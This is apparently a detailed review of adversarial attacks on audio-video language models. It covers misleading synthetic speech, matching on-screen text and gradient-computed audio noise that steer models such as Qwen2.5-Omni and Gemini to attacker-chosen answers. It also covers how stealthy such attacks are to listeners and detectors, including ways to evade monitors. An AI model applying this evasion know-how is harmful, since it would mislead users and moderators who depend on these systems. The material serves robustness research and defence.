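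Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) compared several audio measures with listeners' judgments in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ordered the clips as listeners did. SNR had a correlation of 0.18 with similarity ratings. The best existing measure had a correlation of 0.44 with listeners' choices between two clips, and a model trained for the purpose reached 0.65. SNR compares clips sample by sample, which is meaningless when pitch or speed changes, as it did in some of the test clips, so SNR probably does better on added noise alone. All the clips were music, and the noise in them was random rather than computed to fool a model.

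### Measuring changes to the picture

The maximum pixel change is the video equivalent of the peak level. It guarantees a minimum value of the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which compares the mean squared change with the full brightness range. With pixel values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 ÷ mean squared change)

PSNR is higher when the change is smaller. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the mean squared change cannot exceed ε², so PSNR is at least 20 log₁₀(1 ÷ ε). A limit of 16/255 therefore guarantees a PSNR of at least about 24 dB. Each halving of the limit raises this minimum by about 6 dB, to about 30 dB at 8/255 and 36 dB at 4/255.

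PSNR does not measure where in the frame a change is. A caption that switches 0.1% of the pixels from black to white has a PSNR of 30 dB. In a full high-definition frame, 0.1% is about 2,000 pixels, enough for a small but readable word. Faint noise of 8/255 over the whole frame also has a PSNR of about 30 dB.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images:

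SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) ÷ [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

x and y are matching windows in the two images, μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. SSIM is sensitive to noise in smooth areas such as skin and sky, where people also tend to notice it. But it also drops when an image shifts by a few pixels, which few viewers would notice, and it gives no extra weight to a face or a word. The protected portraits in *SyncBreaker* have a PSNR of about 29.6 dB and an SSIM of 0.69 on one test set. Zhang and colleagues describe them as perceptually close to the originals, but an SSIM that far below 1 makes this doubtful without a test on viewers.

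LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) runs two images through a neural network and measures the distance between their features, so lower values mean greater similarity. It usually matches human judgements of photographs better than PSNR does. However, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that small perturbations can mislead such measures, as they can other neural networks, and that perturbations computed against LPIPS can also mislead other measures. An attacker who keeps LPIPS low while computing the perturbation may therefore get a good score even though the change is visible. An evaluator should judge the result with a measure that the attacker did not optimise.

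All of these measures apply to single images. To score a video, researchers can average over the frames, but this misses flicker. Suppose a change brightens every even frame by 4/255 and darkens every odd frame by the same amount. Each frame has a PSNR of 36 dB and an SSIM close to 1. At 25 frames per second, the whole picture flickers 12.5 times a second, near the rate at which the eye is most sensitive. A fixed pattern of the same strength would get the same PSNR and look like a slightly dirty lens. A simple check for flicker is the average size of the difference between successive changes:

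flicker = average of |δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| over all pixels and frames

It is zero for the fixed pattern and 8/255 for the alternating one. Averaging can also hide a brief fault, since one badly damaged frame barely changes the mean over 250 frames. The worst frame's score is therefore worth reporting separately.

### Asking people

In a forced-choice test, participants hear or see two clips and pick one. If they are asked which clip was altered, guessing gives 50% correct answers on average. In 100 independent trials, 59 correct answers are enough to reject guessing at the usual 5% level. A small test can easily miss a real difference. With 20 trials the threshold is 15, and a listener who can pick the altered clip 65% of the time would fall short of it about three times in four. Liu and colleagues instead asked which of two altered versions sounded more like the original. The answers rank the changes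 but do not show whether anyone would notice the quieter one.

In a same-or-different test, participants judge whether two clips are identical. Some pairs must be identical so that researchers can distinguish good hearing from a readiness to answer "different". For example, suppose one listener answers "different" for 60% of altered pairs and 10% of identical ones, and another does so for 90% and 40%. A simple formula from signal-detection theory calculates sensitivity by subtracting the z-score of the false alarm rate from the z-score of the correct detection rate. Both listeners have a sensitivity of about 1.5, so they differ only in how readily they answer "different".

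Rating tests measure how bad a change is. In MUSHRA, a standard method for audio, listeners compare several versions of a clip with a labelled original and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately degraded version. Researchers can exclude listeners who rate the hidden original low. MUSHRA works well for clearly audible differences but is less suited to barely audible ones. Liu and colleagues used a simpler five-point scale, from 1 for identical to 5 for dissimilar, and collected at least five ratings for each pair.

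Free report is the stealth test closest to real life. Participants watch a clip once, without seeing the original, and then describe anything odd. They do not know that the study is about hidden changes. The method needs many participants, because each one stops being naive after the first direct question.

Priming explains much of the difference between these methods. Chen and Ghadiyaram asked participants whether they thought someone had added a voice to the clip, and how much of the added speech they could understand. People who are asked the first question know what to listen for, so they probably notice more than ordinary viewers would. Knowing the words has an even stronger effect, since distorted speech often becomes clear once a listener has read the transcript. Researchers who judge their own attacks by ear are therefore likely to overestimate how intelligible the added speech is.

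Playback equipment also affects whether people notice a perturbation. Headphones reveal faint hiss that a phone speaker in a kitchen would hide, so a change that passes a headphone test will probably pass in most places. Liu and colleagues' 200 volunteers, 50 of whom had a background in music, used their own good headphones in quiet rooms. For video, screen size, brightness and viewing distance have similar effects.

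The number of ratings limits how precisely a study can measure stealth. Chen and Ghadiyaram collected 180 ratings from 16 people, spread over unaltered clips and clips with speech added at seven volumes. Each condition therefore received about 22 ratings. If people notice a voice in 5 of 22 ratings, the true share could plausibly be between 10% and 43%.

### Combining success and stealth

Dai and colleagues argue that the simplest comparison, which lists each attack's success and stealth under the same limit on changes to each pixel or audio sample, is misleading. An earlier benchmark of 23 attacks on image classifiers, all at 16/255, had found that almost all the stronger attacks were less stealthy than plain projected gradient descent. Dai and colleagues ran each attack at limits from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted success against stealth. Projected gradient descent succeeded only 32% of the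 time at 16/255. The stronger attacks reached 32% at much smaller limits, where they were also stealthier than projected gradient descent, which reversed the benchmark's conclusion.

With a full curve, an evaluator can compare stealth at a fixed success rate or success at a fixed level of stealth. In Dai and colleagues' study, for instance, five attacks had LPIPS scores ranging from 0.042 to 0.320 at a success rate of about 63%. The frontier consists of the best points from all the curves. If two curves cross, which attack is better depends on how much stealth the attacker needs.

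For audio-video models, it is usually fairer to compare attacks' success at a fixed level of stealth than the reverse. The stealth level can be based on human perception, such as the loudness at which one listener in ten notices something, while any chosen success rate is arbitrary. The level should come from a test on people, because the comparison is only as good as the stealth measure. The attacks must also be compared on the same clips, with the same definition of success and the same access to the model.

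Single scores are more convenient but hide the trade-off. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) multiplies an attack's success rate by the average reward for its successful examples, with smaller changes getting higher rewards. An attack with 90% success and an average reward of 0.4 scores 0.36, the same as one with 40% success and an average reward of 0.9. The two would suit very different attackers.

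Correlations can also mislead. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) covers 3,500 combinations of attacks, models, budgets and medical images, and finds almost no correlation between success and SSIM, PSNR or the overall size of the change. This does not refute the trade-off, because for one group of models success was already 75.5% at the smallest budget and rose to only 79.0% at a budget 16 times larger, which left little room for a correlation to appear. The three distortion measures correlated with one another at 0.87 or more, so reporting all three adds little to reporting one.

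*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, similarly finds that for most attacks, the images that fool more models are no easier for people to spot. Because it compares different images from the same attack, it does not show what would happen if an attacker altered a given image more strongly.

Average success and average stealth also don't show whether attacks succeed and go unnoticed on the same clips. If an attack succeeds on half the clips and goes unnoticed on half, the share on which it does both could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Counting only the successes that people or a detector miss solves this directly. Chen and Ghadiyaram's data don't allow this, because people rated different videos from the ones used to test the model.

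For statistical stealth, researchers often report a detector's AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random altered clip a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. It averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones too high for any platform to accept. For example, if 100 of a million uploads are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate flags 90 attacks and about 10,000 clean clips. The detection rate at a stated, low false-alarm rate is therefore more useful to a platform than the AUC.

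### The lack of an agreed measure

*The Power of Decaying Steps* cites earlier work to note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure imperceptibility, and it uses seven measures. Increasing one setting of its attack improved five of the measures, but not the maximum pixel change or FID. FID compares a set of altered images with a set of clean ones, so it does not measure individual images.

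Dai and colleagues report nine measures, which also give conflicting results. Images from their strongest unmodified attack score as more natural than those from projected gradient descent on NIQE, which is computed without reference to the original image (6.75 against 8.29, where lower is better). But on LPIPS, the same images are almost twice as far from the originals as those from projected gradient descent (0.293 against 0.155). Dai and colleagues acknowledge that none of the nine measures fully matches human perception and name human studies as the next step.

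Stealth is harder to compare when an attack perturbs both sound and picture, because there is no way to convert between a decibel of SNR and a decibel of PSNR. *SyncBreaker* perturbs a portrait and a speech track, and reports PSNR and SSIM for the portrait and SNR and PESQ for the speech. One attack is clearly stealthier than another only if it is at least as stealthy in both streams and stealthier in one.

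Joint measures exist for ordinary audio-visual quality. Earlier ones combined separate audio and video scores or trained a single network on both streams. *Multimodal Confidence Modeling in Audio-Visual Quality Assessment* (2026) proposes MCM-AVQA, which estimates a confidence for each stream and uses it when combining the two. MCM-AVQA is designed to assess quality rather than attacks, and the paper leaves a wider range of real-world distortions to future work. Before using such a measure for stealth, researchers would have to check that it matches people's reactions to adversarial perturbations and responds to mismatches between the streams. For example, delaying a soundtrack by a fifth of a second leaves every frame and sound intact, but viewers can see that the lips no longer match the speech.

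## How loud must misleading speech be to work, and when do people notice it?

Speech is convenient for studying the trade-off because researchers can adjust its volume without changing anything else and can ask people what they hear. Chen and Ghadiyaram mixed a synthetic voice that names a wrong answer into videos and left the frames and the question unchanged. They then compared the models' answers with human listeners' reports. They call the attack audio typography, after earlier attacks that place misleading text over an image.

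### Models, videos and volume

Chen and Ghadiyaram tested four open models (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen3-Omni-30B, PandaGPT and ChatBridge) and four of Google's commercial Gemini models. The newest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, dates from August 2026 and takes text, images, audio and video, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

Most of the results come from two benchmarks. *WorldSense* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has 1,662 videos, averaging 141 seconds, and multiple-choice questions that require both the sound and the picture. Chen and Ghadiyaram used 1,585 of these questions. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) introduced MMA-Bench, which has 658 clips of about ten seconds in which a visible object makes the sound. Each clip comes with one question about the picture and one about the sound. A third benchmark, Music-AVQA, has questions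 about musical performances.

Volume in this study multiplies the synthetic waveform, so each doubling makes the voice 6 dB louder. The main tests used a volume of 2 and repeated the voice throughout the clip. The setting does not account for how loud the soundtrack is, so a voice that dominates a quiet clip can be inaudible in a noisy one at the same volume.

### Results at full volume

The table shows accuracy and target rate (the share of answers that match the attacker's choice) on WorldSense for the six models that the speech clearly affected.

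| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Target rate before | Target rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 55.7% | 24.9% | 14.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.7% | 24.1% | 17.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 49.3% | 29.1% | 19.7% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.7% | 36.2% | 14.6% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.3% | 37.2% | 9.5% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.1% | 51.7% | 10.0% | 32.2% |

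The rate at which Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the target answer rose from 9.53% to 43.41%, a gain of 33.9 points, while its accuracy fell by 32.1 points. The target gained slightly more answers than the correct option lost, so the voice steered the model towards one answer rather than just confusing it. The target rate rose by only 2.4 points for ChatBridge and 0.5 for PandaGPT.

The same attack was much weaker on MMA-Bench. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the target answer to 24.3% of picture questions and 34.9% of sound questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so for 0.8% and 6.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for 0.2% and 1.7%. One possible reason is that the WorldSense speech states one of the answer options, whereas the MMA-Bench speech only names an object. Another is that MMA-Bench is easier. Gemini 3.7 Flash answers 97% of its picture questions correctly without an attack, so its safety margins are probably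 larger there. The benchmarks differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

Misleading speech also affected answers to questions about the picture alone. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on picture questions fell by 12.9 points in MMA-Bench and 10.8 points in Music-AVQA, even though no frames were altered. On Music-AVQA's sound questions, however, its target rate did not rise. In a content-moderation test, added speech also made this model less likely to label videos as harmful, whether or not they were.

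An attack can influence the model without changing its answer. Chen and Ghadiyaram measured Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's internal scores for the answer options on 113 WorldSense questions. Near the end of the network, the attack had raised the score of the wrong answer it targeted, relative to the other wrong options, on 105 of them. The model answered 28 of the 113 correctly both with and without the attack, and on 27 of those the score had still shifted towards the target. This fits the idea of a safety margin, in which the speech pushes the model towards the target on almost every clip but changes its answer on only some.

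### Meaning and mere sound

Any added sound might disturb a model, so Chen and Ghadiyaram compared several kinds on WorldSense. The table gives the target rates.

| Added sound | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Unrelated speech | 17.1% | 13.5% |
| Speech giving only the target's letter | 23.2% | 33.5% |
| Speech stating the target's content | 64.0% | 35.6% |
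| Speech that a language model wrote to favour the target | 81.8% | 61.4% |

Noise and unrelated speech left the target rate close to its level without an attack and changed accuracy by less than one point, so the meaning of the words accounts for nearly all of the effect. Any claim about the loudness required applies only to a particular kind of sentence, because the wording also matters a great deal. Speech stating the target's content brought Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 35.6% in this test but to 48.3% in the main test, so small differences between separate tests mean little.

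Even unrelated speech sometimes hurts performance. On 100 short sound-classification clips, it lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 55% to between 48% and 51%, while misleading speech lowered it to 23%. In the robot test, the model chose the right task in 180 of 200 trials when it heard an unrelated sentence, the same as with no added speech. With a misleading sentence, it chose the attacker's task in 50 trials.

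Models can give speech too much weight even without an attack. *OmniAssistBench* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as video assistants that receive one request and then must wait for the right moment to respond. All four models in the comparison did better on this task with the sound removed. With the sound on, they tended to mistake background speech for new instructions from the user.

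*Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) reports a related weakness in models given only sound and text. When a speaker in the recording falsely implied that a car horn had sounded, Gemini 3 Pro later gave a time for the horn. For Qwen2.5-Omni, false premises of this general kind succeeded 28.3% of the time as text and 94.6% as speech. Chen and Ghadiyaram found the opposite order for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on WorldSense, where misleading text in the prompt succeeded 76.9% of the time and misleading speech 60.6%. The tasks are very different, and neither result shows that speech is generally more effective than text.

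### What listeners noticed

In the human study, 16 participants gave 180 ratings of 30 source videos, either unaltered or with speech added at one of seven volumes from 0.01 to 2. Each rating covered both noticing an added voice and understanding it.

Chen and Ghadiyaram measured the model's responses separately, using Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 1,385 WorldSense videos. They made new speech tracks for this test and repeated the speech within the first half of each video. Each video had the same speech and target at every volume.

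| Volume | Level compared with volume 2 | Noticed a voice | Understood at least some words | Model's target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | −32 dB | 22.7% | 13.6% | 21.9% |
| 0.1 | −26 dB | 34.8% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 0.25 | −18 dB | 69.6% | 34.8% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 0 dB | 100% | 100% | 54.7% |

At volume 0.05, listeners did not notice the speech in 77.3% of ratings, and the target rate was 3.6 points higher than with the speech muted, or 50 more questions out of 1,385. If the two conditions were independent samples, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.6 to 6.6 points, but the true interval is probably narrower because both conditions used the same questions. Speech that usually went unnoticed therefore changed some answers, but the effect was about a tenth of the 36.4-point rise at volume 2.

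The study's introduction gives a higher figure, 25.1%, for speech that most people could not perceive. This figure comes from volume 0.1, where participants noticed a voice in 34.8% of ratings, so they usually missed the voice, but it was not imperceptible.

As misleading speech gets louder, people's awareness of it rises sooner than the model's error. Between volumes 0.05 and 0.25, the share of ratings in which people noticed a voice rose by 47 points, while the target rate rose by 10. Between 0.25 and 2, noticing rose by another 30 points and the target rate by 22. So most of the attack's strength comes at volumes where listeners usually hear the voice.

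The two curves together give a rough estimate of how many successful attacks go unnoticed, if whether the attack works on a clip is unrelated to whether people notice it. At volume 0.05, the attack adds 3.6 target answers per 100 questions, and 77.3% of those, or 2.8, would go unnoticed. The estimate is about 4 at volumes 0.1 and 0.25 and zero at volume 2, so raising the volume soon stops adding unnoticed successes. However, the assumption may well be wrong. A noisy soundtrack could hide the voice from both the person and the model, in which case the true numbers would be lower.

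### How certain the human figures are

Chen and Ghadiyaram draw 95% confidence intervals on their graph but do not give the numbers, so the intervals here are approximations calculated from the 22 or 23 ratings at each volume. At volume 0.1, participants noticed a voice in 8 of 23 ratings, so the true share could plausibly be between 19% and 55%. At volume 0.25, they noticed one in 16 of 23 ratings, which gives a range of 49% to 84%. At volume 2, they noticed the voice every time, but the true share could still be as low as 86%.

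These ranges are probably too narrow, because each participant gave about 11 ratings and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. Someone who has heard the voice clearly in one video also knows what to listen for in the next. Chance also affected the results in the table, since fewer participants understood some of the words at volume 0.1 than at the quieter 0.05.

Guessing is harder to correct for because Chen and Ghadiyaram included unaltered clips but do not give in their text how often participants reported an added voice in those clips. If that share were 10%, the 22.7% at volume 0.05 would mean that participants really heard the voice in about 14% of ratings, or only about 3% if the share were 20%. False reports are plausible in videos that already contain people talking.

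The people and the model received different videos, so a setting of 0.05 may also have been easier to hear in one set than in the other. The two columns of the table are therefore only roughly comparable.

Only Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has results at volumes that most listeners miss. In a separate WorldSense test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's target rate rose from 39.5% at volume 0.5, the lowest tested, to 47.9% at volume 16, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's rose from 46.2% to 67.8% over the same range. The Gemini model thus kept a larger share of the effect as the voice got quieter. It might also respond more to very faint speech than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B does, but the test did not go low enough to show this.

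### Listening for a voice and watching a video

Unlike the participants, ordinary viewers are not listening for an added voice. People attending to something else can fail to notice a clearly audible sound, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. *The unnoticed zoo* (Utz, Knauss and Carbon, 2022) reviews several experiments on it. In one, listeners followed a conversation between two women while a man walked through the scene and repeated an odd phrase for 19 seconds. Seventy per cent of them missed him, compared with 10% of listeners who followed a conversation between two men instead. In another, 85% of people listening to a sports broadcast failed to notice that the announcer had changed. When a second group was listening for a change, 32% still missed it.

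Watching something closely can also make people miss sounds. *Load-induced inattentional deafness* (Raveh and Lavie, 2014) reports four experiments in which people had to detect a tone during a visual search. They were worse at hearing the tone when the search was harder, even though they expected it and it came on half of the trials.

Casual viewers could therefore notice the misleading speech much less often than Chen and Ghadiyaram's participants did, especially at the middle volumes, but this would depend on the video. The experiment with the two conversations suggests that a viewer following a similar voice would be quite likely to notice the extra one. The study's figures apply more directly to a moderator checking a clip for tampering.

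Asking about voices might also lead people to report ones that are not there, but the evidence is mixed. *Paranormal experiences, sensory-processing sensitivity, and the priming of pareidolia* describes an earlier experiment in which people heard more voices in ambiguous sounds after learning that the study involved paranormal recordings. Its own experiment, with more participants, found no such difference.

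### Noticing and understanding

Noticing a voice is different from understanding it, and this difference also matters in hearing clinics. *Why do I hear but not understand?* points out that hearing impairment is usually defined by how well people detect faint tones, although patients complain most about trouble understanding speech.

In the human study, the gap was widest around volume 0.25. Participants noticed a voice in 16 of 23 ratings, understood at least some words in 8 and understood all of them in only 1. At this volume, the model's target rate rose by 14 points, about four times the effect at volume 0.05. The attack is usually not stealthy here if stealth means that nobody notices a voice, but it nearly always is if stealth means that nobody can tell what the voice claims.

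The right definition depends on the listener's task. Someone watching a street scene may mistake an unintelligible murmur for a passer-by and ignore it. A moderator who hears the same murmur can replay it or turn up the volume. By volume 2, participants understood every word in 82.6% of ratings, and anyone who understands the sentence can tell that it contradicts the picture.

### Models that resist because they hear poorly

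PandaGPT's low target rate appears to reflect poor use of audio, and an earlier experiment supports this. Chen and colleagues replaced the soundtracks of MMA-Bench clips with unrelated ones, such as a dog's bark over a video of a church bell. PandaGPT's accuracy on sound questions fell to a few per cent, while its accuracy on picture questions barely changed. It had been using the picture to answer questions about the sound. A model that does this will ignore misleading speech along with useful sounds.

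A model can score well on unaltered clips even if it does not understand speech. With the soundtrack silenced, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still answered 46.6% of the sound questions correctly, because the object on screen usually reveals the answer. Before testing whether a model resists misleading speech, evaluators should check that it understands speech, using clips in which the picture does not reveal the answer.

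Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview can process misleading speech and still largely resist it. Its target rate on MMA-Bench's sound questions was only 1.7%. That figure alone could mean that the model did not process the speech, but the same kind of attack raised its target rate by 22 points on WorldSense, so it does process the words. It probably gives them less weight when the other evidence is clear.

### Turning the voice up or repeating it

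Chen and Ghadiyaram also measured this trade-off for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMA-Bench, using accuracy to measure success and two automated metrics to measure stealth. As the volume rose from 0.5 to 8, the RMS increase (the rise in the soundtrack's average level) grew from 0.004 to 0.158, and the share of target words that the speech recogniser Whisper could transcribe grew from 51% to 92%.

The waveform became 16 times larger over this range, but the RMS increase became about 40 times larger because the energies of the voice and the soundtrack add. Doubling the voice's volume roughly quadruples the RMS increase while the voice is much quieter than the soundtrack, but only doubles it once the voice dominates. The measure therefore makes quiet speech look extremely stealthy.

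The human study suggests that the speech is audible at every point on this frontier. At volume 0.5, the quietest point, participants noticed a voice in 22 of 23 ratings. The clips were different, so the match is inexact, but Whisper recovered half of the target words at that setting, which also suggests that the speech is audible. Whisper is an imperfect substitute for a human listener, though. *How Private is Low-Frequency Speech Audio in the Wild?* (2024) found that people transcribed degraded speech slightly worse than an open speech recogniser did.

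Repeating the speech gave a better result on the loudness measure than turning it up:

| Setting | Accuracy on sound questions | Accuracy on picture questions | RMS increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four repetitions at volume 1 | 42.2% | 60.1% | 0.033 |
| One repetition at volume 2 | 52.6% | 63.4% | 0.038 |

Playing the phrase four times did more damage to both kinds of question than playing it once at double the volume, and raised the level slightly less. The comparison is roughly fair because both changes quadruple the phrase's total energy. Averaged over both question types, four repetitions also did slightly more damage than one phrase at volume 8, whose RMS increase was almost five times as large.

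Nobody tested whether repetition is less noticeable to people. Each copy gives a listener another chance to notice the voice and understand the words. If a listener independently had a 30% chance of noticing each copy, the chance of noticing at least one of four would be 76%. A repeated sentence also sounds odd in itself. The better frontier for repetition therefore applies only to loudness, and a listening test could reverse it.

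Repetition has diminishing returns on longer videos. On WorldSense, a single phrase raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's target rate from 17.7% without an attack to 44.0%, and fifty repetitions raised it to 61.7%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate rose from 14.6% to 31.5% with one phrase and 45.9% with fifty. For both models, the first phrase had more effect than the other 49 together. A distracted viewer is much more likely to miss one phrase than fifty in a video of more than two minutes, so a test with constant repetition may exaggerate how conspicuous an effective attack has to be.

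### Start time and choice of voice

The timing of the speech makes little difference. On MMA-Bench, moving it from the start of the clip to the eighth second made the attack moderately stronger without changing the RMS increase. On WorldSense, moving it left Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's target rate within 0.2 points of 62%. In the test on 100 sound-classification clips, misleading speech cut accuracy to 23% whether it came early, in the middle or late. A monitor that checks only the opening seconds of a video would therefore miss later attacks that work about as well.

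In that test, late speech received 50.6% of the model's attention to the sound, compared with 42.8% for early speech. Attention is the weight a language model gives to each part of its input. The larger share did not change accuracy, which suggests that attention alone does not determine whether the speech misleads the model.

Switching voices within the same speech synthesiser changed the target rate on WorldSense by about 3 points for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and less than 2 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Three synthesisers gave rates between 29.0% and 38.8% on MMA-Bench's sound questions, but Chen and Ghadiyaram did not match the synthesisers' loudness, which may explain part of the spread. The participants did not compare voices, so it is unknown whether people would mistake some voices for part of the scene more easily than others.

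### Adding matching text to the picture

Speech works better if text on the screen names the same wrong answer. The table shows target rates on MMA-Bench.

| Model | Question about | Speech only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Picture | 24.3% | 50.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Sound | 34.9% | 46.2% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Picture | 2.4% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
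| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Sound | 6.2% | 10.2% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Picture | 0.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Sound | 6.7% | 12.2% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Picture | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Sound | 1.7% | 2.6% | 5.7% |

If speech and text acted independently on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, using both would succeed on about 62% of picture questions and 65% of sound questions. The actual rates were about 20 points higher, so the two reinforce each other. On Gemini 3.7 Flash, using both succeeded on sound questions at about the rate expected if the two acted independently, and on picture questions adding speech to the text did not increase the success rate.

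The voice and the text reinforce each other only when they name the same wrong answer. When they named different ones, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on picture questions still fell by 56 points, compared with 60 when they agreed, but its answers split, with 57.6% following the text and 20.5% following the voice. In the robot test, the voice alone misled the model in 25% of trials, and adding matching text to the camera image raised the rate to 70%.

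It is unknown how much more noticeable the text makes an attack, because the human study covered only speech. Viewers can usually read text that a model can read. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, however, matching text might let an attacker achieve the same success rate with a quieter voice. Chen and Ghadiyaram did not vary the volume and the text together, so their data cannot show whether adding text and lowering the voice would make the whole attack less noticeable.

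### Training a model to ignore misleading speech

Chen and Ghadiyaram tried to reduce the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which means training the existing model further on new examples. They used 998 ten-second clips with misleading speech added, and taught the model to label the original sound. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same clips without the speech.

Training with misleading speech lowered the target rate on the attacked WorldSense questions from 60.6% to 52.0%. Training on clean clips lowered it only to 58.3%, so most of the improvement came from the misleading examples. Accuracy under attack rose from 24.1% to 28.1%. Without any training, a written reminder to distrust spoken directions about the answer lowered the target rate only to 58.8%.

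The difference between the two trained models persisted when Chen and Ghadiyaram repeated the training with other random seeds. Over three runs, the target rate averaged 51.8% for models trained with misleading speech and 58.0% for those trained without it. Training with misleading speech reduced accuracy on unaltered questions by about 0.9 points.

The training speech differed from the test speech in voice, wording, loudness and repetition, so the model learned something more general than one particular recording. But the model still gave the attacker's answer more than half the time. The evaluation used volume 2, at which listeners always noticed the voice, so it does not show whether the training also helps against speech that most people miss.

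## Can noise computed from the model's gradients succeed while staying quiet?

Speech can mislead a model only if the model can make out the words, which limits how quiet the speech can be. Computed noise contains no words, so in principle it could work at levels nobody would hear. *SoundBreak* is the most detailed test of this idea on models that process audio and video together. Hussain and colleagues use full access to the model to compute a single perturbation for all clips, and add it only to the soundtrack.

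Hussain and colleagues mainly attacked VideoLLaMA2, and they repeated two of the attacks on Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. The main test uses 2,000 multiple-choice questions about videos of everyday scenes, taken from the AVQA dataset. VideoLLaMA2 answers 95.6% of them correctly without an attack, and the success rate is the share of those correct answers that the attack makes wrong. The figures below come from the January 2026 version. Their July revision adds a fourth model and simulated room echo, and they report that the attacks remain effective with the echo.

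### What each attack disturbs

The study compares six objectives, which are quantities the attacker raises or lowers while computing the noise. The encoder objective pushes the features of the altered soundtrack away from those of the original, so every later stage receives features that misrepresent the sound.

Three objectives act on the language model's attention. One lowers attention to the picture, another raises attention to the sound, and the third pushes the whole attention pattern towards a random pattern. The hidden-state objective changes the language model's internal features at every layer. The output-likelihood objective lowers the probability of the correct answer without specifying what the model should output instead. A seventh attack combines all six objectives with equal weight.

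Noise meant to draw attention to the sound raised the average attention score for sound from 9.0 to 21.5, and the combined attack raised it to 29.2. Noise meant to draw attention away from the picture had less effect, lowering the picture's score only from 15.5 to 13.5. Apparently, an attacker who controls only the sound can make the model rely more on the sound but can do little to make it ignore the picture.

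The best layers of the language model to target depend on the attack's objective. The audio-attention attack succeeded on 39.8% of questions when it targeted only the first 10 of the 28 layers, compared with 2.0% for the last 10. The picture-attention attack worked best on layers 11 to 18, succeeding on 27.9% of questions, compared with about 2% for either the first 10 or the last 10. Hussain and colleagues conclude that targeting all layers together is most effective, but their figures support this only for audio attention. The hidden-state attack, for example, succeeded on 32.9% of questions when it targeted the first 10 layers and 15.1% when it targeted all of them.

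### Success and distortion side by side

The table shows attack success on AVQA and two measures of distortion. Stealthier attacks have a lower LPIPS, computed here on spectrogram images, and a higher scale-invariant SNR (SI-SNR).

| Objective | Success rate | LPIPS | SI-SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six combined | 96.0% | 0.14 | −6.2 dB |
| Audio encoder | 89.1% | 0.08 | −1.8 dB |
| Attention to sound | 56.2% | 0.06 | 0.3 dB |
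| Attention to picture | 18.7% | 0.07 | −1.0 dB |
| Attention structure | 17.2% | 0.06 | 0.1 dB |
| Hidden states | 15.1% | 0.06 | 0.6 dB |
| Output likelihood | 10.3% | 0.22 | −11.5 dB |

The loudest attack, the output-likelihood noise, is also the least effective. It has about 14 times the energy of the original sound and changes one correct answer in ten. The audio-attention noise has slightly less energy than the original sound but changes more than half of the correct answers, so loudness alone does not make the model fail. This comparison partly makes up for the lack of a random-noise control in the January version.

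Four of the attacks lie on the frontier of success rate and SI-SNR, meaning that no other attack is both more successful and quieter: hidden states, attention to sound, audio encoder and all six combined. The audio-attention attack succeeds 41 points more often than the hidden-state attack, with noise only 0.2 dB louder. The encoder attack gains another 33 points with noise 2.1 dB louder still. The combined attack adds the most noise for the smallest gain, with a further 4.5 dB for only 7 more points.

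The combined attack lowers accuracy to 3.9%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so it does more than hide the soundtrack from the model. The wrong answers also come with high confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average confidence was 0.93 for clean clips and 0.85 under the combined attack, so a monitor that looks for uncertain answers would probably miss most of the failures.

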